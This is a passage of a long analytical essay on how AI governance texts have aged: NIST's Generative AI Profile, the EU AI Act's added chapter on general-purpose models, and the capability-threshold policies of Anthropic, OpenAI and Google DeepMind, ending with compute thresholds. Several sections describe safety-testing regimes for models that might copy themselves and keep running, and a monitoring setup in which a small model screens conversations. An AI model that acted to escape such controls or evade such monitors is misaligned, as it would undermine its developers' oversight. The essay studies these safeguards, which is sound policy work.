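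In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion document on generative AI. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. A profile, in NIST's terms, adapts the framework's general advice to a particular technology, sector or use. This one describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Area | Risks in the Profile |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
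| Truth and trust | confabulation, which means stating falsehoods with confidence; damage to information integrity; unhealthy relations between people and AI, such as relying on it too much |
| Rights and fairness | loss of data privacy; infringement of intellectual property; harmful bias and outputs that become too alike |
| Security and supply | weaker information security; faults in data, models or other components from suppliers |
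| Environment | energy use and other environmental effects |

NIST then suggested just over 200 actions, organized under the framework's existing functions and tasks. Many concern testing before release, tracing where content came from, or reporting incidents. A draft from April 2024 had contained thirteen risks and more than 400 actions. Over the next three months, NIST cut the actions by about half in response to public comments, not because the technology had changed. Still, the detailed advice was far less settled than the seven characteristics.

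Some of the twelve risks fit easily under those characteristics. Confabulation is a failure of validity and reliability, and a model that explains how to make a nerve agent is unsafe. Copyright does not clearly fit any of the seven, although one of the framework's tasks already mentioned infringing other people's intellectual property.

### Whether a list that needs an annex has lasted

There is a good case that NIST's list has lasted. NIST did not have to remove or reword any of the seven characteristics to accommodate generative AI. It had also planned for profiles from the start, so the 2024 document used the framework as intended. Bennett Moses recommended a similar arrangement for legislation. Companies that had organised their reviews around the four functions could add new tests without starting again. Courts likewise needed later cases to apply the old rule on signatures to telegrams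 and emails, and few people would say the rule had failed because of that.

On the other hand, a language model developer who had only NIST's 2023 framework would have found little about invented references or help with weapons, which were the things they most needed to know about. NIST's lag, measured to the first explicit coverage, was almost twenty months, compared with a little over eleven for the OECD's definition. Also, if authors can add an annex whenever the main text falls short, no list can ever fail, so we can't learn anything from a list's survival.

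A fairer test is to ask what a developer would do differently without the annex. Large companies would probably still test for biological weapons risks, since Anthropic had adopted a policy on them in September 2023, ten months before NIST published its Profile. A hospital or an insurer buying a chatbot might miss several of the twelve risks. Readers like these now get most of their guidance from the annex, and the seven characteristics serve mainly to organise it. The characteristics have lasted as a structure, but they are not sufficient guidance on their own. A comparison of property lists with capability thresholds should therefore count annexes as well as revisions of the main text.

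Like NIST, other bodies added supporting documents, because even the shortest lists needed longer explanations of how to use them. The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on its new definition in March 2024, four months after adopting the definition. UNESCO produced one assessment of how ready a country is to apply its Recommendation and another of the ethical effects of particular systems. The EU experts also had a checklist.

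Annexes can also become outdated in ways the main text does not. NIST wrote its Profile specifically for generative AI, and as agents spread, people soon asked whether they needed separate guidance. The main framework is changing for a different reason. In July 2025, the White House ordered NIST to remove several subjects from it.

### The list that nobody has revised

The EU's seven requirements, the oldest of these lists, still have their original wording. In July 2026 the European Commission's page on the guidelines offered the 2019 text and the 2020 checklist, with no later edition of either. UNESCO's Recommendation is also unchanged since member states adopted it in 2021, but UNESCO continues to develop tools for applying it.

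The EU experts' mandate ended in 2020, and nobody has since had the job of updating their guidelines. This may explain the seven years without a revision better than the quality of the wording does. The OECD, by contrast, had instructed a committee to report on its principles within five years, which almost guaranteed that someone would look for faults.

People still use the EU's list. In 2026, the OECD's catalogue listed the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* as a self-assessment tool. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, built it into the ethics questions that applicants answer about their own projects. Lawmakers also referred to the seven requirements in the preamble to the EU AI Act of 2024. The requirements therefore affect some decisions, but mostly through funding conditions and laws that other people wrote.

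The 2020 checklist's flexibility partly makes up for its age, because organisations can leave out questions that do not apply and add their own. A company that offers a general chatbot can still use the checklist if it first decides which uses to assess. That decision largely determines which risks the company will find, but the checklist contains little guidance on how to make it.

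## 2021 to 2024: how general-purpose models forced a rewrite of the EU AI Act

The EU experts wrote their 2020 checklist for systems with a known job. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the EU AI Act, rests on the same assumption. The Commission took most of its requirements for risky systems from the experts' guidelines and backed them with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Over the next three years, lawmakers had to revise the draft to cover models that can do many different jobs, which makes the Act the clearest legal test so far of technology-neutral drafting.

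### The draft of April 2021

The Commission wanted a definition of AI that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". It defined AI as software that pursues human-defined objectives, generates outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, and was developed using at least one technique listed in an annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*. The annex listed machine learning (including deep learning, the basis of today's chatbots), systems built on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical and search methods.

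In slides presenting the draft for the Commission, Scalzo explained that the definition should be neutral enough to cover techniques not yet developed, while the annex gave companies legal certainty. In the public consultation, many respondents had asked for a technology-neutral framework, and most had also asked for a narrow, precise definition. The annex looks like an attempt to satisfy both requests. The Commission could update it without new legislation, as long as any additions resembled the techniques already listed.

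Most duties depended on what a system was for. The plan in Scalzo's slides was to regulate "concrete high-risk use cases" instead of the technology itself. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, or if its provider intended it for a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses fell into eight areas, including recruitment, credit and border control. The provider, usually the company that developed and sold the system, set this "intended purpose" in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

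The Commission borrowed the idea of classifying systems by their intended purpose from product safety law, where it works well because the maker of a lift knows what the lift is for. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, use good data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and make their systems appropriately accurate and robust. Providers of other systems had very few duties, although they had to ensure that people knew when they were dealing with a chatbot.

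Five days before the Commission published the draft Act, the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) predicted close scrutiny of its definition of AI. Lawmakers rewrote that definition, but the concept of "intended purpose" caused more trouble.

### How a model without a purpose fell through

Models with no single purpose already existed. In May 2020, almost a year before the draft, OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write articles without separate training for each task. Applying the draft to such a model, step by step, exposes the gap:

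1. The model counts as an AI system, because deep learning is in the annex and text is a form of content.
2. It is not high-risk. Its developer offers it for writing and answering questions in general, and Annex III contains no such use. The developer may well foresee that some customers will use it for recruitment, but foreseeable misuse matters only for systems that are already high-risk.
3. A customer starts using the model for recruitment. Under Article 28, anyone who changed a system's intended purpose took over the provider's duties, but only if the system had been high-risk to begin with.
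4. Another customer builds a recruitment product on top of the model. This company does become a provider of a high-risk system, and has to answer for training data it has never seen. The Commission expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate", but put this in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own.

A developer of a general-purpose model could not simply have followed the high-risk rules voluntarily, because they depended on a system's intended purpose. Accuracy had to be appropriate to that purpose, and training data had to suit the people and places the provider intended the system for. The Commission also defined "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It is hard to see how anyone could apply these tests to a model that summarises medical records for one customer and writes advertisements for another.

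The proposal would have let the Commission add techniques to Annex I and new uses to Annex III, though the new uses had to fall within the eight areas already listed there. Neither power would have let it impose duties on a model with no stated use. The drafters expected techniques and uses to change, but they assumed that each system's maker would choose a use for it. "Intended purpose" therefore aged much as "mother" had in family law, since in both cases a new technology undid the assumption behind the term.

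### Repairs by governments and Parliament

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT was released. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Slovenia proposed that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. This would have turned the gap into an explicit exemption. The text also mentioned "generative AI systems", so its drafters knew what kind of product was coming.

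France took the opposite approach when it chaired the talks. In May 2022, governments discussed a French text that defined general-purpose systems and set requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records a new part of the Act, Title IA, for general-purpose systems. Title IA would apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and the Commission would work out later how to adapt those requirements. Providers would be exempt if they ruled out all high-risk uses in good faith.

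Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should not be left to the EU's administration. The Council's plan resembled the arrangement Bennett Moses had recommended, in which legislators set the aim and a faster body supplies the details. The drawback, which Bitkom's objection points to, is that companies would not have known what they had to do until the details arrived.

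Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council also shortened the list of techniques to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This left out the statistical methods. Slovenia had already tried to keep traditional software out of the definition. The original list covered too many older programs, and no new technique fell outside it.

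The European Parliament approved its own version of the Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and aligned the definition of AI with the OECD's (GALA, 2023). This version added an article on "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which covers models "trained on broad data at scale" that can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have had duties regardless of how customers used their models, including achieving appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity. In effect, Parliament tried to apply a property list directly to the model, without considering its purpose.

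Negotiators dropped most of that list. The final Act, dated 13 June 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality". Providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce EU-wide risks.

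The final Act drops the annex of techniques, and its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's revised wording. The coverage lag, from ChatGPT's release to the signing of the Act, was about eighteen and a half months, close to NIST's. Providers of new general-purpose models did not have to comply until August 2025, fourteen months after the signing.

### What lawmakers kept and what they added

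The old duties on high-risk systems survived so well that those on data, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness are still Articles 10, 14 and 15. Lawmakers did soften some of the wording, as the copy in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows readers to check:

| Duty | Draft of 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | data must be "sufficiently representative", and error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" |
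| Human oversight | overseers can "fully understand" the system's abilities and limits, and can stop it | overseers can "properly understand" the relevant abilities and limits, and can stop it |
| Accuracy and robustness | an appropriate level for the intended purpose, kept up throughout the system's life | an appropriate level, kept up throughout the system's life |

The changes to the data duty weaken it, because some conduct that would have broken the earlier version complies with the later one. The changes can be explained without chatbots, since few banks could have shown that the data behind even a simple credit score was complete and free of errors.

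Unlike these duties, the chapter on general-purpose models regulates a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. If the developer then builds the model into its own product, the duties for models apply on top of those for systems, under Recital 97. Enforcement also differs. In a note on the negotiations in 2023, the Council of the EU said that national authorities would continue to supervise AI systems, while the rules for general-purpose models needed a more centralised regulator, the new AI Office.

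The systemic-risk tier also added a kind of capability threshold to a law that had grown out of a property list. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Newer ways of building models have since made this figure less reliable.

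Unlike Anthropic's weapons threshold, which describes a particular danger, the EU's threshold compares a model with the leading ones. It can hardly become outdated, because it rises whenever those models improve. Read literally, though, the definition could stop covering a model once its rivals overtake it, even if the model remains just as able to cause harm. The presumption based on training computation limits this problem, since the amount of computation used to train a model does not shrink.

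Recital 110 lists the dangers, which include models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Lawmakers thus brought several old concerns from property lists into the new chapter as possible effects of a powerful model.

### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 5,000 applications for 200 jobs. It subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to score each application out of ten, and has its recruiters read only those that score eight or more. The chatbot marks people down for gaps in employment, so it rejects many women who have taken time off to raise children.

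Under the 2021 draft, a program built to screen job applications would clearly have been high-risk, because Annex III included systems for "screening or filtering applications". But the chatbot's developer had not intended it for recruitment, the chain had only used an existing system, and Article 28 did not cover people who found a high-risk use for an ordinary one. The draft's rule on chatbots, reproduced in KEI's *New EU AI legislation*, applied to people who interact with an AI system. The applicants never interacted with the chatbot, so the rule would not have required anyone to tell them that it had scored them. They could still have relied on discrimination and data protection law, though mostly after the event.

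Lawmakers closed this gap in the final Act. Article 25 places the provider's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

| Question | Draft of 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot high-risk when the developer sells it? | No | No |
| Does it become high-risk when the chain screens applicants with it? | Probably not | Yes, if this changes its intended purpose |
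| Who must then check it for bias? | Nobody, under this law | The chain, as the new provider |
| Must the developer help? | Only a recital on cooperation | Yes, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses |
| Does the developer have duties for the underlying model? | No | Yes, whatever the chain does |
| Must the chain tell applicants? | No | Yes |

The draft would have worked better if the chain had bought a screening product that a software company had built on the chatbot's model. That company would have been the provider of a high-risk system under both texts. The 2021 gap was therefore narrower than it first appears, but it included the cheapest and easiest way to use a chatbot.

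Under the final Act, the supermarket may not realise that typing a request into a chatbot could make it the provider of a high-risk system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer who calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" for that reason. The supermarket must also answer for a model whose training data it cannot inspect, and the model's developer can avoid handing over documents by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

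If the chain trained the model further on its past hiring decisions, it would probably not become responsible for the model as a whole. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, puts the threshold for that at roughly one-third of the computation used in the original training, which is far beyond a supermarket's budget. The chain would still be responsible for the screening system. It has some time to prepare because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses.

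### Did neutral drafting fail?

The Commission's 2021 proposal arguably failed. It promised a future-proof definition and flexible ways of updating the law, but before the law was finished, legislators had to discard the annex, rewrite the definition, add a chapter and create a regulator. The Commission could not have made any of these changes with its updating powers.

A scholarly commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that the initial draft did not cover general-purpose models and links their addition to the rapid spread of generative AI. This explanation fits the final chapter, and ChatGPT surely made an exemption harder to defend. But the Slovenian and French texts came before ChatGPT. Government lawyers could find the gap by comparing the draft with products that already existed, so the Commission cannot blame the omission on an unforeseeable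 invention.

The high-risk duties still have the same subjects, order and article numbers as in the 2021 proposal, which supports the view that the Act's core lasted. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) said the text still took the same conceptual approach as the proposal. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* called the same text "a significant departure", mainly because of its new definitions and its way of classifying systems. Both descriptions are accurate, because Parliament kept most of the duties for providers of high-risk systems but changed which companies had any duties.

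Even so, lawmakers did more than add a module. The supermarket becomes responsible through Article 25, a part of the old structure that they had to amend. The new chapter also covers harms that no amendment of that kind could reach. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, there is no employer or bank to take over the provider's duties, and Annex III has no entry for making weapons, so only a duty on the model's developer can address the risk.

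The technique-neutral wording in the 2021 proposal worked. The definition covered large language models, and so did the annex, although experience with earlier law suggested that the most specific part of a text would go out of date first. The proposal also assumed that whoever makes an AI system decides what it is for, and this assumption about business failed. Drafters can remove every reference to a technique and still leave an assumption like that in place.

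The Act still assumes that a system's intended purpose can be identified. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that this can be hard for general-purpose and agentic systems, which makes them hard to assign to a risk category. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it tried to clarify which systems count as safety components. Under the amending regulation, this depends on the intended purpose, "as determined by the provider".

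## 2023 to 2024: the first capability thresholds and their early revision

While EU lawmakers were adding a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act, three companies that build such models wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, according to METR, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. Anthropic was the first of the three to revise its policy, after thirteen months, and it explained the main changes. Its explanations help distinguish rules that new research had made outdated from rules that had never worked.

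### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day, including its own Claude 2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

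The company planned to test a model each time its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, even during training. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

For autonomy, Anthropic described five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They included writing a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and adding a feature to Flask, an open-source tool for building websites. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with about $1,000 of computation for each try, and it triggered the alarm if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic had no comparable numbers for biological weapons because it was still developing those tests with outside experts.

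If a model triggered the alarm before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. What came next depended on the findings:

- If the tests had been too cautious, the company would write new ones and amend the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would wait until the security measures were in place.
- If the model had already passed ASL-3, staff would lock down the weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

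Before Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model, world-class experts would also have to try and fail to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject area. It would have to keep records of users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It reasoned that definitions of every future level "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". OECD governments had hoped that their own principles would "stand the test of time".

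### OpenAI's beta framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company graded each as low, medium, high or critical. Its definitions for weapons and persuasion give an idea of the scale:

| Level | Weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about as useful as textbooks and search engines | about as persuasive as a low-quality article |
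| Medium | gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece |
| High | lets someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | lets anyone create a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering without human help | can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |

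OpenAI planned to test its models often enough to catch any real change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Testers would score each model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. If a model scored high without safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten security against theft.

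The levels had no pass marks. In its sample scorecard OpenAI put the letters X and Y where percentages would go, and it called its estimates of the levels "speculative". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the advance commitments but added the hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version. (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 has three categories, and persuasion is no longer among them.)

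### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set seven Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach one of them if it could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. A model that passed one of these "early warning" tests might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

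Google DeepMind would then write a response plan. The company described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, but hadn't yet matched them to thresholds. If the right protections weren't ready, it would pause development or release, or take other steps such as designing a more precise test.

Google DeepMind's (2024) framework was the least binding of the three texts. The company described it as exploratory, judged that existing models could not pose the risks it covered, and gave itself until early 2025 to implement it.

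### Effective compute as a testing trigger

All three companies used effective compute to decide when to test, because a plain count of FLOP doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then finds a method that gets the same performance from half the computation and uses it to train a new model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model as good as the new one. Effective compute has risen fourfold, so Anthropic's policy would require testing, although the plain FLOP count, which the EU uses for its presumption of systemic risk, has only doubled.

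Developers can't measure effective compute directly, so they have to infer it from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In 2024 Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted mix of data from areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric. Effective compute also excludes improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools. Anthropic had no way to measure those gains, so it used calendar time as a substitute.

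The triggers can be converted into months using Anthropic's own estimates. Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, and that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these make effective compute grow nearly twelvefold a year.

| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Time this takes at the average pace | Calendar trigger |
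|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 2 times | a little over 3 months | none |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | just under 7 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | almost 9 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | just under 7 months | 6 months |

At that pace, Anthropic's three-month testing interval would have passed twice before effective compute quadrupled. The interval therefore triggered most of the testing under the first policy, and extending it to six months roughly halved the number of full test rounds.

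Anthropic also used effective compute for its safety buffer. It wanted its tests to raise the alarm while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If danger begins at 600 units, the alarm is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units doesn't trigger it, and the next test is due by 396 units, which still leaves some room for training to continue while staff run the tests. Google DeepMind made both its interval and its buffer sixfold, which would put the next test at 594 units unless the three-month limit came first.

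The safety buffer could work only if Anthropic could tell from a model's test results that the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from dangerous capabilities, and it turned out that Anthropic couldn't tell.

### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

Anthropic explained version 2.0 in a changelog. These are the main changes to testing and safeguards:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
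|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | specified in advance | a written case that the model is far enough from the threshold | fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best ones change too often for the board to approve each time |
| Timing | fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements | the shorter interval made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
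| Safety buffer | sixfold | informal forecasts | the science cannot yet support a precise figure |
| Effort to draw out hidden abilities | 1% of the cost of training | whatever a realistic attacker could manage | specific methods may go out of date |
| ASL-3 safeguards | a list of measures | results that the measures must achieve | room to adapt as understanding improves |

In the written case, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe, run tests showing that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the case was good enough.

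Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reversed the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 until testing produced a warning sign. Under version 2.0, it stayed there only while Anthropic could argue convincingly that it belonged there. Otherwise, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might have to adopt ASL-3 protections for models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold, because it could not rule out the risk. In that respect version 2.0 was more cautious despite its vaguer wording, although the people judging the argument ran the company that wanted to release the model.

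The new standard for safeguards was weaker in at least one respect. The 2023 standard required that expert testers fail to get help that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse. The 2024 standard required only that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to consistently get help that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm. A model that gave significant help, but not enough to greatly increase an attacker's ability, would have failed the 2023 standard but might pass the 2024 one.

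Anthropic also added a provision, not listed in the changelog, for models that needed ASL-3 protections before those protections were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, provided these gave the same level of assurance. Version 1.0 had allowed minimum extra safeguards for a model already on sale, but not for one still in training.

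Anthropic moved many details of the safeguards to a web page, which gave "non-binding descriptions" of four planned layers of protection, from vetting special users to fixing jailbreaks after they occur. In one possible setup, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now long out of date, but Anthropic did not have to amend its policy to replace them. NIST had made a similar division that July, when it put its advice on generative AI in a separate profile.

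### What had dated and what had never worked

Along with the new version, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the old one. Besides finishing one round of tests three days late, it admitted three lapses:

- It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which on one reading it was obliged to do.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
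- In one subject area, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It drew one lesson about the policy's wording, which needed more flexibility, and another about compliance, which the company needed a better way to track.

The autonomy tasks are the clearest case of a rule that went out of date. Anthropic had said from the start that they would almost certainly change, and one of them required a particular open model from 2023, MPT-7B-Instruct. Within a year its staff had tests that they considered a stronger measure of the same two-to-eight-hour standard. Better testing methods overtook the tasks; Anthropic did not report that models had outgrown them. (It also turned the autonomy threshold itself into a checkpoint that leads to further testing.)

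The buffer was unworkable from the start, rather than made obsolete by later changes in AI, because Anthropic had put a number on something it still hoped to learn how to measure. No method existed in 2023 or 2024 for predicting how much more effective compute would make a model dangerous. In the meantime, Anthropic relied on rough predictions and on its observation that abilities were improving fairly smoothly.

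The 1% figure is harder to classify. Anthropic cited only the general risk that methods go stale, but growth in training budgets would have exposed a flaw in the figure anyway. One per cent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, and one per cent of a $1 billion run is $10 million, but a thief's budget does not grow because the developer has spent more. Tying the effort to a realistic attacker fixes this, though someone then has to decide what a realistic attacker can afford.

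Technology did not force the other two changes. The three-month interval failed because it created too much work, and faster progress in AI would, if anything, have been a reason to keep it. Anthropic replaced the list of ASL-3 safeguards because it expected the list to become a constraint. It had not yet classed any model as ASL-3, so the full list had never applied to a release.

Of the five changes, only the one to the tests clearly happened because new research had made a rule outdated. The changes partly support the expectation from earlier law that the most specific parts of a text go out of date first. Those parts did go first, but mostly because Anthropic had written them before it knew how to carry them out. The procedural promises, which don't depend on how anyone tests a model, lasted longer. According to GovAI, the commitments to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to keep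 updating the policy lasted through version 2.2.

### Whether the policy became too vague

Some outside readers of the first policy had wanted more numbers. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested defining the levels by the risk a model would pose without safeguards. For example, a company that set ASL-4 at a risk of one in 10,000 per year would set ASL-3 at one in a million, a hundred times lower. Anthropic instead adopted a version that it described in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "more flexible and nuanced".

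The argument against that flexibility is that it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its commitments. Of the four lapses, an outsider could still identify a late round of tests under version 2.0 by counting the days. But changing the autonomy tasks would no longer break any rule, and the sixfold buffer would no longer be required. Weak efforts to draw out a model's abilities would still fall short of the policy, but people could disagree about what counts as too weak.

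Anthropic replies that fixed methods become outdated and that staff who must follow them run worse tests. The late round of testing supports this to some extent, since the company said the extra three days had improved the results. Precise written rules had not always helped outsiders either. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an attentive reader could only guess how the "red line" and "yellow line" in Anthropic's test reports related to the sixfold buffer.

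Companies may also satisfy precise requirements without becoming safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a developer that treats safety rules as boxes to tick can easily tick them all and make the rules worthless. He worried more that the developer would fail to anticipate a sudden jump in ability. Neither fixed tests nor arguments that rely on past trends, as Anthropic's forecasts did, protect well against such a jump.

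Anthropic has the stronger argument on the buffer, because a number that nobody can measure gives false comfort. Its argument on safeguards is weaker. For example, it could have kept the 30-day minimum for records in the binding text and still left the choice of classifiers open. Version 2.0 shows that Anthropic could combine specific figures with flexible requirements, since it includes an estimate that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5–10% of the company's employees. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of its reasoning when it released a model. Outsiders could examine those summaries, but judging the reasoning takes more expertise than checking whether records were kept for 30 days.

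Meanwhile, the description of the danger became more precise. Version 1.0 referred only to a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. In version 2.0, Anthropic introduced the weapons threshold based on people with basic technical backgrounds, and told its assessors to assume these people had funding and up to a year. The baseline was what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, so improvements in other AI models would not weaken the standard. The prediction that company thresholds would become vaguer therefore holds for the tests and safeguards in this revision, but not for the weapons threshold.

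## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and the rules that count training compute

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided how often to test their models, they adjusted training compute to account for better algorithms. Lawmakers chose the unadjusted count of training FLOP, which is easier to check. In 2023 that count was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Reasoning models made it less reliable, because they get part of their ability from computation done after training.

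### Why lawmakers count computation

A law that demands extra scrutiny for dangerous models has to identify them early, before there is a model to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best measure for this. Models trained with more compute usually predict text better, and those that predict text better are usually more capable. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can help verify the estimate without learning trade secrets. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms.

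Training compute is easy to calculate from the hardware. An Nvidia A100, a chip many developers have used for training, can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Roughly a thousand of these chips running at full speed for a year would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would reach 10²⁶.

| Law or policy | Threshold | What developers above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
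|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | notify the government, share safety test results, report how they protect the weights | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | in force |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | publish a safety framework if they are large, report serious incidents | in force |
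| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, compares the EU's threshold with the one both states chose, which is ten times higher. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, American bills took their high thresholds from the 2023 order. The number therefore remains in use even though the order is no longer in force. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that no policy using 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ had come with an explanation of why that figure was right.

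### The arithmetic of training and answering

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a widely used approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

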